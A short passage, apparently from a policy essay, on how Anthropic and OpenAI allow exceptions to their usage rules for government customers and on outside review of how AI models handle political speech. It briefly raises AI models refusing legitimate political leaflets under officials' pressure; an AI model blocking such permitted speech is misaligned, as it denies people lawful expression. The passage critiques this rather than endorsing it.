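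Exceptions to the rules also need public scrutiny. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may approve otherwise forbidden uses for particular partners. Neither policy expressly allows or rules out false voting information under these exceptions. Both companies could expressly rule it out, since no government agency has a legitimate reason to give its own voters a false election date.

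Outside review can help show where a rule blocks legitimate speech. Anthropic is working with three organizations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, to examine how its models handle political conversations and other free expression. The reviewers should also ask whether officials helped write the rules. If a state pressed a developer to refuse leaflets like the Minnesota group's, the refusal would no longer be a purely private decision, and the group could argue that the state was using the company to suppress speech the state could not punish directly.
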